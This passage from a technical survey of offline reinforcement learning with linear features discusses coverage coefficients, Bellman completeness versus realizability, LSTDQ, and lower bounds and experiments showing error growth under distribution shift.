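**Pessimistic value iteration.** Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, consider problems with H steps and K recorded trajectories. Starting from the last step, their algorithm regresses the reward plus the estimated next value on φ. It then subtracts a penalty of the kind described earlier for linear features,

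β √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ), where Λ_h = I + Σ φφᵀ

and the sum runs over the data for step h. The policy takes the action with the highest penalised value.

The penalty is not linear in φ, so the penalised value function lies outside the linear class, and Bellman completeness does not apply to the next regression. Jin and colleagues therefore assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the reward is linear in φ and the transition probabilities have the form P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀm(s′) for some unknown m. The expected next value of any function V is then φ(s, a)ᵀ Σ_{s′} m(s′)V(s′), which is linear in φ even if V is not.

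With high probability, the loss relative to the optimal policy is at most

2β Σ_h E_{π*}[ √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) ]

where β is of order dH, up to logarithmic factors. If there is one feature per state-action pair and the transitions and optimal policy are deterministic, each term is 1/√(N_h + 1), where N_h is the number of times the data contain the optimal policy's pair at step h. The counts of all other pairs are irrelevant. More generally, if the data cover the optimal policy's features in every direction up to a constant factor, the loss is of order d^(3/2)H²/√K.

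Jin and colleagues also show that in the worst case, every algorithm loses at least a constant times the sum in this bound. Their upper bound is larger by a factor of β. Part of β comes from reusing data. Each regression's targets depend on a value function fitted to the same trajectories, so the analysis must cover every function that could result. Using separate trajectories for each step reduces β from order dH to order √d · H, but each regression then has only K/H trajectories.

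*Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill, 2021) avoids the non-linear penalty and keeps the critic linear by changing the regression coefficients directly. If ŵ_h is the regression solution at step h, the critic can use any w_h = ŵ_h + ξ_h with ξ_hᵀΛ_hξ_h ≤ α_h². It chooses the changes at all steps together to minimise the estimated return from the initial state, which is a second-order cone program.

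The estimate is pessimistic only for the initial state, but this is enough because the guarantee concerns the return. Because the critic is linear in the policy's features, the actor and critic are compatible, and the actor adds ηw_h to the policy parameters at each step.

The weaker assumption is that for any log-linear policy and any linear function within given norm limits, the Bellman operator gives a function within ε_h of a linear one at every state-action pair. Zanette and colleagues prove that this holds in every low-rank process, a form of linear process, and also in some others. With values scaled to be at most 1 in size, T rounds of updates give, for every comparator at once,

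J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ_h α_h √(φ̄_hᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ̄_h) + Σ_h ε_h + 4H√(log|A|/T)

where φ̄_h is the comparator's mean feature at step h. This coverage term uses the length of the mean feature, so it is never larger than the mean length in Jin and colleagues' bound.

The tolerance α_h is of order √d + ε_h√n_h, where n_h is the number of samples at step h. Since Λ_h grows in proportion to n_h, the √d term contributes an error that shrinks as 1/√n_h. The ε_h√n_h term contributes about 2ε_h times the square root of the coverage coefficient, however many samples there are. Distribution shift therefore amplifies the misfit of a linear critic, as it does the misfit of the actor's regression. For the case with no misfit, Zanette and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their coverage term up to logarithmic factors.

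Both previous methods solve an optimisation problem or a regression for each step of a finite horizon. *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* (Gabbianelli, Neu and colleagues, 2024) uses stochastic gradient steps instead, and covers discounted returns and long-run average rewards.

They start from a linear program that searches for the occupancy with the highest average reward, subject to the balance equation. In a linear process, the reward and the transitions depend on the occupancy only through its mean feature λ, so the search needs only d numbers for this part of the problem. Let ω be the vector of reward coefficients, θ the critic's parameters and v the estimated state values. The gradient with respect to λ is a vector g that contains the unknown reward and transition coefficients. Multiplying it by Σ_D gives an average that the data can supply:

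Σ_D g = E_{d^D}[ φ(s, a)(r + γv(s′) − θᵀφ(s, a)) ]

Writing λ = Σ_Dβ makes this the gradient with respect to β, so each recorded transition gives an unbiased estimate and the method does not need to know Σ_D. The cost is linear in the number of samples. To find a policy within ε of the comparator, the method needs a number of samples of order

d² C² log|A| / ((1 − γ)⁴ε⁴), where C = φ̄ᵀΣ_D⁻²φ̄

Here C is this feature coefficient, not the density coefficient. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for the other two methods.

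### Why Σ_D⁻² is a stronger requirement than Σ_D⁻¹

The extra power of Σ_D⁻¹ comes from the change of variable. The method searches for β inside a ball that must contain the solution Σ_D⁻¹φ̄, whose squared length is φ̄ᵀΣ_D⁻²φ̄. The alternative λ = Σ_D^(1/2)β has the solution Σ_D^(−1/2)φ̄, whose squared length is φ̄ᵀΣ_D⁻¹φ̄, but estimating its gradients requires Σ_D.

The quantity with Σ_D⁻¹ is also the average square of the correction weight φ̄ᵀΣ_D⁻¹φ(s, a) on the data, while the quantity with Σ_D⁻² is the squared length of the weight's coefficient vector. A large coefficient on a feature that rarely appears in the data has little effect on the average square but counts in full towards the squared length.

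In a direction where Σ_D has eigenvalue x, the first quantity divides the squared mean feature by x and the second divides it by x². If no feature vector is longer than 1, all eigenvalues are at most 1, so the Σ_D⁻² version is never smaller. With one indicator feature per state-action pair, it is the plain sum of the squared density ratios:

φ̄ᵀΣ_D⁻²φ̄ = Σ_{s,a} (d^π_cp(s, a)/d^D(s, a))²

For the coin-flip data and the policy that always takes action 1, the Σ_D⁻² version of coverage is (4/3)² + 4² ≈ 17.8, compared with 2.67 for the Σ_D⁻¹ version. Even when the data come from the comparator policy itself, the Σ_D⁻² version equals the number of state-action pairs, whereas the Σ_D⁻¹ version equals 1. The Σ_D⁻² version also depends on the units of the features, so halving every feature multiplies it by four but leaves the Σ_D⁻¹ version unchanged.

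The sample bound for the version that is given Σ_D has d³ in place of d², which offsets part of its advantage. In the coin-flip example, where d = 4, the version without Σ_D still needs about 11 times as many samples, up to constants.

### Low inherent Bellman error

The linear actor-critic needs the Bellman operator of every log-linear policy to map linear functions to nearly linear ones. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume this only for greedy policies. The inherent Bellman error ε_BE is the largest distance between

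R(s, a) + γE[ max_{a′} φ(s′, a′)ᵀθ ]

and the nearest linear function of φ(s, a), over all θ within a norm limit. Value iteration repeatedly computes this expression, so some condition of this kind is hard to avoid.

They give an efficient algorithm that competes with any policy that the data cover well, and its suboptimality scales with √ε_BE. If ε_BE is 0.0001, for example, the error is of order 0.01, before factors for coverage, dimension and horizon. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this square-root scaling. When ε_BE = 0, the error disappears as the dataset grows.

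The algorithm uses perturbed linear policies, which add Gaussian noise ξ, with variance σ² in each coordinate, to a parameter vector w and take the action that maximises φ(s, a)ᵀ(w + ξ). Their action probabilities change smoothly with w. A purely greedy actor could satisfy the assumption, but small changes in the critic could then completely change the policy from one round to the next.

The noise also links these policies to the greedy assumption. Integration by parts for the normal distribution gives, for every vector v,

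φ(s′, π_w)ᵀv = E_ξ[ (ξᵀv/σ²) · max_a φ(s′, a)ᵀ(w + ξ) ]

The left side is the next-state value that a linear critic with parameters v assigns to the perturbed policy. The right side is a weighted average of greedy values. By assumption, the expectation of each greedy value over s′ is nearly linear in φ(s, a), so the expectation of the left side is also nearly linear. The weights have typical size ‖v‖/σ, so the deviation from linearity is of order ε_BE/σ.

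More noise reduces the critic's error term, ε_BE/σ, but moves the policy further from the greedy one, which adds an error of order σ if w has length about 1. The sum σ + ε_BE/σ is smallest at σ = √ε_BE, which gives the square-root rate. This argument does not work for log-linear policies, because they correspond to independent noise on each action's score instead of noise in the parameters.

### Least-squares temporal difference estimation

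All the methods so far assume that the Bellman operator maps a whole class of functions to linear or nearly linear ones. Realizability is a much weaker assumption, requiring only that the true value function is linear, Q^π(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ*. Least-squares temporal difference estimation for Q-functions (LSTDQ) can work under realizability alone.

The Bellman equation says that φ(s, a)ᵀθ* − γφ(s′, π)ᵀθ* equals the reward on average, given s and a. It may seem natural to regress r on φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, π), but the random next state makes this regressor noisy, and the noise biases the coefficients however large the dataset is. LSTDQ avoids this by multiplying the equation by φ(s, a) before averaging:

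Aθ* = b, where A = E_{d^D}[ φ(s, a)(φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, π))ᵀ ] and b = E_{d^D}[ φ(s, a) r ]

The noise then averages to zero because it is unrelated to φ(s, a). Econometricians call a variable used this way an instrument. The learner estimates A and b from the data and solves for θ. With a linear class, the corrected Bellman residual minimisation described earlier gives the same solution.

Without completeness, good coverage by Σ_D does not guarantee that this equation has a unique solution. Consider a process with one feature, γ = 1/2 and a single action. Every trajectory starts in a state with feature 1 and reward 0. It then moves to a state with feature 2, where it stays and receives a reward of θ* at each step. The values of the two states are θ* and 2θ*, so the value function is linear. Suppose the data contain only the first state. Then Σ_D = 1, the target's mean feature is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5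 × 2 = 1.5, and C_lin is only 2.25. But

A = 1 × (1 − ½ × 2) = 0

and b = 0, so every θ satisfies the equation. No amount of data from the first state can determine θ*.

Completeness fails here because the next feature is twice the current one in the first state but equal to it in the second, so no single B predicts both. LSTDQ extrapolates the doubling to later steps, even though it happens only once.

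One possible measure of coverage is 1/σ_min(A), where σ_min(A) is the smallest singular value of A, because it is infinite when A cannot be inverted. Jiang and Xie point out that this quantity mixes coverage with other factors and that little is known about it when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. It also changes with the units of the features and does not depend on where trajectories start. For example, if Σ_D is the identity and A is diagonal with entries 0.001 and 1, then 1/σ_min(A) = 1,000. But if φ_0 = (0, 1), the return depends only on the second parameter, which the data determine well.

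### Coverage in the feature dynamics

Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, propose a coefficient that takes the starting feature into account, which they call feature-dynamics coverage:

C_φ = (1 − γ)² φ_0ᵀ A⁻¹ Σ_D A⁻ᵀ φ_0

For a large enough dataset, the error of LSTDQ is at most of order

(V_max/(1 − γ)) · √(C_φ log(1/δ)/n)

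plus terms that shrink faster than 1/√n. The leading term does not contain d, because estimating the return requires θ to be accurate only in the direction φ_0. The smaller terms and the required dataset size can still depend on 1/σ_min(A). A second version of the bound removes this dependence by using the sample estimates of A and Σ_D, at the cost of replacing log(1/δ) with d + log(1/δ). If φ_0 is known, the user can compute the coefficient in this second bound directly from the logs.

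To interpret C_φ, let B now be the best linear predictor of the next feature on the data, whether or not it is exact. Start from φ_0 and apply B repeatedly. If the discounted sum converges, it gives a predicted mean feature

φ̃ = (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥0} γ^t B^tφ_0, and C_φ = φ̃ᵀΣ_D⁻¹φ̃

This has the same form as C_lin, but follows the features through the fitted linear dynamics instead of the true process. If the second state in the one-feature example has feature g instead of 2, and the rewards are adjusted so that the value function stays linear, then B = g. The predicted features are then 1, g, g², …, while the true features are 1, g, g, ….

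| Feature of the second state, g | C_lin | C_φ | Factor by which LSTDQ multiplies an error in the average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.56 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 2.10 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.25 | Infinite | Infinite |

The last column is √C_φ/(1 − γ), so C_φ captures the instability that C_lin misses. For g above 2, the sum diverges and the interpretation no longer holds, but A is invertible again and the original formula for C_φ still applies.

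C_φ also has a correction weight, (1 − γ)φ_0ᵀA⁻¹φ(s, a), and equals the second moment of that weight on the data. Multiplying the recorded rewards by the weight and averaging gives (1 − γ)J(π). Under stronger assumptions, C_φ reduces to several earlier coefficients.

| Additional condition | What C_φ becomes |
|---|---|
| One-step problem (γ = 0) | φ_0ᵀΣ_D⁻¹φ_0, as in linear regression |
| One indicator per state-action pair | Second moment of the density ratio |
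| One indicator per group of states and action | Second moment of the density ratio between groups (aggregated concentrability) |
| Bellman completeness | C_lin |

The third row applies to state abstractions, which treat a group of similar states as one, and to policies that act the same way throughout a group. B then describes an abstract process whose transitions average the true ones over the recorded states in each group. If most of the data in a group come from states that lead to a rarely recorded group, C_φ can be large even if the target policy never reaches that second group. In the last row, B predicts the next feature exactly, so the fitted and true dynamics give the same mean feature.

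Amortila and colleagues also find a new condition under which C_φ is at most 1. The features must include a constant, the discounted sum must converge, and the mean recorded feature must equal both φ_0 and the mean next feature under π. Earlier conditions of this type compared the distributions of the current and next state-action pairs instead of just their mean features.

These results apply to evaluating one fixed policy. In an actor-critic method, both A and φ_0 depend on the current policy, so C_φ changes in every round, and bounding the critic's error this way requires a small C_φ for each policy the actor produces. The earlier bounds could use coverage of the comparator alone because completeness made the critic's Bellman error linear for every policy. With realizability alone, LSTDQ only ensures that the product of the Bellman error and each feature averages to zero on the data, which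 does not control the average Bellman error under the comparator.

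## Where good coverage still fails: lower bounds and experiments

With realizability alone, LSTDQ can fail even when the data cover the target policy's features well. Lower bounds show that no other algorithm can avoid this failure in general. In some of the hard problems used to prove these bounds, the data leave out states that the target policy visits, but others satisfy density coverage with a small coefficient.

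### How each step multiplies the error

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, consider evaluating a fixed policy over H steps without discounting. They assume that the Q-function of every policy is linear in d known features of length at most 1, and that the second-moment matrix of the recorded features is I/d at every step. The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix, 1/d, is the largest possible for features of this length. Ordinary least squares would need a number of samples proportional to d for a one-step problem, but for H steps every algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate the policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9.

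Let m = d/2. In the hard problem, each step has m ordinary states and one special state. Every trajectory starts in the first special state and moves to the next one at each step, whatever the policy does. The data contain only ordinary states. Before the last step, action 1 in an ordinary state gives zero reward and leads to the next special state. The features for action 1 in the m ordinary states are orthogonal unit vectors, and the special state's feature is their sum divided by √m, also a unit vector.

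Suppose a learner works backwards from the last step by least squares and estimates the next special state's value as v. Action 1 leads to that next special state from every ordinary state, so the regression sets all m coefficients to v. The estimate for the current special state is then m · v/√m = √m · v. If v is wrong by e, the new estimate is wrong by √m · e.

At the last step, the ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1 with mean r_0, which is either 0 or m^(−H/2). The special states' rewards make their true values also grow by a factor of √m per step, so the policy's value at the start is either 0 or 1.

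With d = 8 features and H = 10 steps, m is 4, the error doubles at each step, and r_0 is either 0 or 1/1024. If the learner has 80,000 tuples per step, the estimate of each coefficient at the last step uses 10,000 rewards and has a standard error of 0.01.

| Step | Special state's value if r_0 = 1/1024 | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
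| 5 | 0.063 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.12 |

The estimate at step 1 is far too noisy to tell a value of 0 from a value of 1. Eight million tuples per step would reduce its standard error to 0.51, and each extra step in the horizon would quadruple the data required. Other algorithms cannot avoid this problem, because only the rewards recorded at the last step depend on r_0, and telling a mean of 0 from a mean of 1/1024 takes about a million of them.

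The missing assumption is Bellman completeness. Suppose a linear function assigns the value v to the next special state. The Bellman operator then assigns v to every ordinary state under action 1, and v plus a fixed reward to the current special state. But a linear function that equals v at the ordinary states must equal √m · v at the special state, and the two values at the special state agree only if v is the true value. With completeness, an error of e would reach the special state without growing, and the number of samples needed would be polynomial in d and H.

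Density coverage also fails here, since the data contain none of the states that the policy visits. One recorded visit to the first special state would distinguish the two cases, because the reward there is 0 in one and 0.5 in the other. Feature coverage still looks good, as φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is only d = 8 at each special state.

A milder distribution shift would also help. Let C_h be the largest ratio, over all directions, of the squared size of the features that the target policy meets one step after the recorded data to the squared size of the features recorded at step h. Wang and colleagues show that the squared error of least squares is at most C_1 · C_2 ⋯ C_H times a polynomial in d and H, divided by √N. In the hard problem, each C_h can be d/2 or more. Even a moderate shift makes the bound large over many steps. Ten factors of 1.1 multiply to 2.6, but ten factors of 2 multiply to 1,024. Compatibility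 would make no difference, because the policy is fixed and all the error is in the critic.

The result extends from evaluating a policy to choosing one. Suppose the learner can either take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and stop, or enter the hard problem. Choosing well requires knowing whether the hard problem is worth 0 or 1. In a second construction, a single real policy collects the data and only the target policy's Q-function has to be linear. The learner still needs a number of samples exponential in H, at least on the order of (d/2 − 1)^(H/2).

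### Discounting and the smallest eigenvalue

Discounting reduces the effect of later errors, but it does not always stop them from growing. Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021), in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove a similar lower bound for discounted problems with dγ² > 1. They set the smallest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix to q/d, where q can be anything from γ² to 1. Estimating a state's value to within ε then takes at least of order

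d · exp(c dγ²) / (γ²(q − γ²)ε²)

samples, for some constant c > 0. The exponent contains the number of features instead of the horizon, because each layer of states that multiplies the error needs its own features.

At q = 1, the best possible feature coverage, the number of samples required is exponential in d. At q = γ², no amount of data is enough, as Amortila, Jiang and Xie had already shown in 2020. With γ = 0.99, γ² is about 0.98, so reducing the smallest eigenvalue by 2% from its best value makes the problem impossible to solve.

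The data in this construction come from two groups of states. Each state in the first group earns no reward, and its feature is γ times that of the state it leads to, so φ − γφ′ is zero and every parameter vector satisfies the Bellman equation there. At q = γ², the data contain only this group. A larger q adds states from the second group, some of which give informative rewards, but their errors grow from layer to layer as before. LSTDQ failed on the earlier one-feature example for the same reason as in the first group. The feature in that example doubles from one state to the next and γ = 1/2, so φ − γφ′ is again zero.

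Chen and colleagues also give a condition that rules out this growth. The second moment of the next features must be at most C_next times that of the recorded features in every direction, with C_next < 1/γ², and the data must cover the starting feature. Each round of least-squares policy evaluation then multiplies the existing error by roughly γ√C_next, which is less than 1. Realizability is then enough, and the required number of samples is polynomial in d and 1/ε.

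In the one-feature example, a second feature value of 2 gives C_next = 4, which equals 1/γ². If the value is 1.9 instead, γ√C_next is 0.95, and the errors from all rounds add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times the original error. This matches the factor calculated for LSTDQ.

The condition becomes very strict when γ is close to 1. It allows the second moment to grow by up to 23% in any direction at γ = 0.9, but by only 2% at γ = 0.99. Data from the target policy's long-run distribution satisfy it, with C_next = 1. The positive results for linear critics assume Bellman completeness, so they do not need such a small shift.

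### Density coverage without completeness

In these linear examples, the data lack states that matter to the target policy. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability would not be enough even if the data covered every policy. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their proof uses problems with two actions and a class F of only two functions. F contains the Q-function of every policy, and the density coverage coefficient is at most 16 for every policy at every time step. Yet with S states, finding a good policy takes at least on the order of S^(1/3) samples, and S can be arbitrarily large.

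Only the first action matters. Action 1 leads to a state with a known reward. Action 2 leads to a random state in a hidden subset of a large set of intermediate states. From there the process moves to X with probability α and otherwise to Y. Intermediate states outside the subset lead to Z with probability β and otherwise to Y. No policy can reach these states, but the data contain all intermediate states equally often. X, Y and Z are absorbing, with rewards per step of 1, 0 and α/β.

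The learner has to distinguish between two families of problems.

| Property | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden subset | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability α of moving from the subset to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability β of moving from outside the subset to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Recorded share of moves to X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
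| Better first action | Action 1 | Action 2 |

The total numbers of moves to X, Y and Z do not distinguish the two families, because their expected shares are the same in both. A reward from Z would identify the family, but no policy can reach Z, so density coverage does not require the data to include its reward. The value functions cannot be used to identify the subset either, because an intermediate state has value γα/(1 − γ) whether it is inside or outside the subset, since β · (α/β) = α.

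The learner's remaining option is to find an intermediate state that action 2 reached in one tuple and see where it leads in another. Such repeats are very rare in a large state space. With 10^12 intermediate states and 100,000 tuples, the expected number of repeats of any kind is below 0.002. Without repeats, the data look almost the same in both families, so the learner can only guess. Choosing the wrong first action lowers the return by γ²/(8(1 − γ)), or about 1.0 out of a maximum of 10 at γ = 0.9.

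Here too, the missing assumption is completeness. Applying the second family's Bellman operator to f_1, the Q-function in the first family, gives a value three times as high inside the subset as outside. A complete class would therefore need a separate function for each possible subset, and log|F| would grow in proportion to S. The usual guarantee would still hold, but it would depend on the number of states.

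A stronger coverage condition would also solve the problem. The strict condition on single transitions, P(s′ | s, a) ≤ C · d^D(s′), requires the data to include Z, since some recorded states lead there. As Foster and colleagues note, a 2021 algorithm by Xie and Jiang needs only this condition and realizability. Deterministic transitions would also help, because the target r + γf(s′, π) would have no variance and the learner could estimate the squared Bellman error without the correction that requires completeness.

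This problem would become easy if we removed from the data every intermediate state that action 2 cannot reach, because the share of moves to X would then equal α. Foster and colleagues call the problem over-coverage. The data satisfy the density condition, but they include irrelevant states that the learner cannot distinguish from the useful ones. Compatibility would not help, because a single parameter for the first action already makes the actor compatible with any critic. By contrast, in the two bandits that showed how local policy updates can fail, the critic was exact and the actor failed.

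One objection is that no policy could have collected these data. In a second result, Foster and colleagues use a mixture of distributions that real policies produce. Some states are then common in the data but rare at the time steps that matter. Apart from constants, the required number of samples is at least the smallest of

S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ))

so it can be exponential in the coverage coefficient or in the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ).

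### Coverage after grouping states

The data in that second result come only from the first two steps of each trajectory. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) extends the lower bound to complete trajectories from a single behaviour policy. The number of samples needed to evaluate a fixed policy in its construction grows exponentially with H, even though the problems have only two actions, a small realizable class and a density coverage coefficient polynomial in H.

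They also identify a quantity that determines the worst-case number of samples. If every function in F treats two states identically, F gives the learner no reason to separate them, and in a large state space each is likely to appear in the data at most once. The learner can do little better than treat them as one. Grouping all such states gives an averaged process like the one for state abstractions in the previous section. For a deterministic target policy π, its probability of moving from group g to group g′ is

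P̄(g′ | g) = Σ_{s∈g} d^D(s, π(s)) P(g′ | s, π(s)) / Σ_{s∈g} d^D(s, π(s))

The aggregated concentrability coefficient compares how often the target policy visits each group with how often the data contain that group. The numerator of this ratio is computed in the averaged process rather than the true one.

In the first construction by Foster and colleagues, all intermediate states form one group. After action 2, the averaged process moves to Z with probability 3/8, although the true process never does. Z is missing from the data, so the ratio of its probability under the averaged process to its probability in the data is infinite, while the ordinary concentrability coefficient is at most 16.

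Jia and colleagues prove both upper and lower bounds in terms of the aggregated coefficient. This coefficient is never larger than the one in the strict condition on single transitions, which explains why that condition is sufficient. In one of their examples, the data match the occupancy of a real policy and the ordinary coefficient is of order H³, but the aggregated coefficient is exponential in H.

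Jia and colleagues show that, in the worst case, learning can remain hard even with complete trajectories, which show which later states follow from which earlier ones. They convert any problem that is hard with separate transitions from a behaviour policy into one that is hard with complete trajectories.

Completeness would again restore a guarantee in terms of the ordinary coefficient. A small enough shift would also restore one. For example, if the target policy itself collected the data, the averaged process would visit each group exactly as often as it appears in the data.

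### Completeness with coverage of only the optimal policy

Completeness would remove all of these failures, but it is not enough for every type of method. Methods such as conservative Q-learning, a widely used algorithm that lowers the estimated values of poorly supported actions, approximate only the optimal Q-function, Q\*. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that such methods can fail when the data cover only an optimal policy, even if F contains Q\* and is Bellman-complete.

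In their example, F has four functions and the optimal policy's density coverage coefficient is at most 2. The first action is u or v, one with a mean reward of 1/2 and the other with 1/2 + Δ. The better action leads to a random state in a large group W_B, and the other leads to one in a group W_A. All states in W_B lead to s_B, where the recorded action z is optimal. All states in W_A lead to s_A, where the best action is x or y. The data contain neither x nor y, so a learner that ends up in s_A has to guess between them.

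The safe choice is therefore the first action that leads to W_B, but F assigns the same optimal value to every state in both groups. The learner can identify the right action from the first rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or it can wait for a state in W_A or W_B to appear in two different tuples, which takes about √S. To come within ε of the optimal return, it needs at least of order

(1/ε) · min(√S, 1/Δ²)

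samples. At Δ = 0.001, for example, 1/Δ² is one million. With complete trajectories, the minimum also includes 2^H, and the bound is weaker by a factor polynomial in H.

This result does not contradict the earlier guarantees for pessimistic methods, which require F to also contain the value functions of the other candidate policies. For instance, the policy that always chooses z in the last step has a lower value from W_A than from W_B, so a class containing its value function would have to separate the two groups. Data that covered every policy would also solve the problem, because they would include x and y in s_A. Compatibility would not help, because the learner still could not determine which first action is safe.

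Liu and colleagues divide the learner's loss into two parts, one from choosing a policy while several optimal Q-functions remain plausible, and one from errors in estimating Q\*. They give three conditions that control each part.

| Condition | Part it controls | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Value gap | Choosing a policy | In every state, the best action is better than the others by a fixed margin |
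| Regularisation | Choosing a policy | The objective penalises departures from a reference policy |
| Curved decision boundary | Choosing a policy | An alternative to the value gap that also suits continuous actions |
| Weight realizability | Estimating Q\* | The learner has a class that contains the necessary weights on the data |
| Bellman completeness | Estimating Q\* | The Bellman operator maps F into a known class |
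| Low Bellman rank | Estimating Q\* | The average Bellman errors have a low-rank structure |

Any of the first three conditions makes learning possible when combined with any of the last three. Earlier work had covered only two of these nine combinations, both using weight realizability. For one of them, regularisation with weight realizability, Liu and colleagues reduce the required number of samples from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε².

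Low Bellman rank is enough for learning only when the data is collected in a special way and satisfies a stronger form of feature coverage. With standard data or standard coverage, learning can be impossible even if one of the first three conditions holds. The lower bound also shows why a value gap helps, because the first rewards are enough to identify the better action if Δ is not too small.

### Experiments with features from trained networks

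These lower bounds describe the worst case, so they don't show how much the errors grow in practice. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, tested this on six standard control tasks: balancing a pole, driving a car up a hill, and four that involve making a simulated body walk, hop or run. For each task, they trained a policy online and then tried to estimate its value offline, using the outputs of the trained value network's last hidden layer as features. A linear function of these features could therefore represent the network's own value estimates.

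Each dataset contained one million samples from the target policy, plus either 0.5, 1 or 2 million samples from random actions or one million from one of four weaker policies. The researchers ran LSTDQ and fitted Q-iteration for a fixed policy, and reported results for the regularisation strength that gave the lowest error. A real user could not choose the strength this way without knowing the true values.

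The table gives LSTDQ's root mean squared error over 100 states, averaged over five repetitions.

| Task | Mean true value | Target data only | 0.5 million random samples added | 1 million added | 2 million added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 412 | 44.0 | 48.1 | 57.9 | 72.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,054 | 24.9 | 27.5 | 30.1 | 36.7 |
| Hopper | 321 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

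With two million random samples, the error was nearly eight times as large in Hopper and five times as large in Walker2d, where it reached 20% of the mean value. The error rose by 65% in Ant and 47% in HalfCheetah, though the HalfCheetah result is uncertain because the final error had a standard deviation of 21 across repetitions.

Fitted Q-iteration was less stable. With data from weaker policies, its error exceeded 1,000 in 9 of the 24 combinations of task and policy, including all four in Ant. In some cases the error grew exponentially with the number of rounds. The estimate was rarely accurate enough to compare policies. Its error was smaller than the average difference in value between the target and the weaker policy in only five combinations, four of them in HalfCheetah.

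Adding data from a weaker policy did not always make results worse than adding data from a stronger one. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, adding data from the second-best of the four weaker policies produced an error above 1,000, while adding data from the third-best produced an error of 9. Results were still sensitive to the added data when random features replaced the network's features.

Wang and colleagues also simulated the error growth without reward noise. They drew 100 features for each recorded state-action pair and its successor from the same normal distribution, and made the true value function exactly linear. The error of fitted Q-iteration still grew exponentially over 100 rounds, though more slowly with 200 pairs than with 100. With so few pairs, the second-moment matrices of the current and next features can differ greatly in some directions, even though the features come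 from the same distribution.

Wang and colleagues attribute the errors on the control tasks to features that can represent the target policy's value function but are not Bellman-complete. Poor density coverage does not explain the errors. At least a third of every dataset came from the target policy, so no state-action pair was more than about three times as common in that policy's trajectories as in the data. Wang and colleagues note that importance sampling with the correct weights would therefore have worked well.

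The experiments do not test completeness directly, and realizability may have failed too. The network learned its features while improving its own policy, so a linear function of them may fit the target policy's values poorly in states that only random actions reach. Adding such states could then worsen the regression even if completeness held. A milder distribution shift reduced the errors in most cases, but the smallest errors came from data collected entirely by the target policy, where averaging the recorded returns would also have given an estimate.
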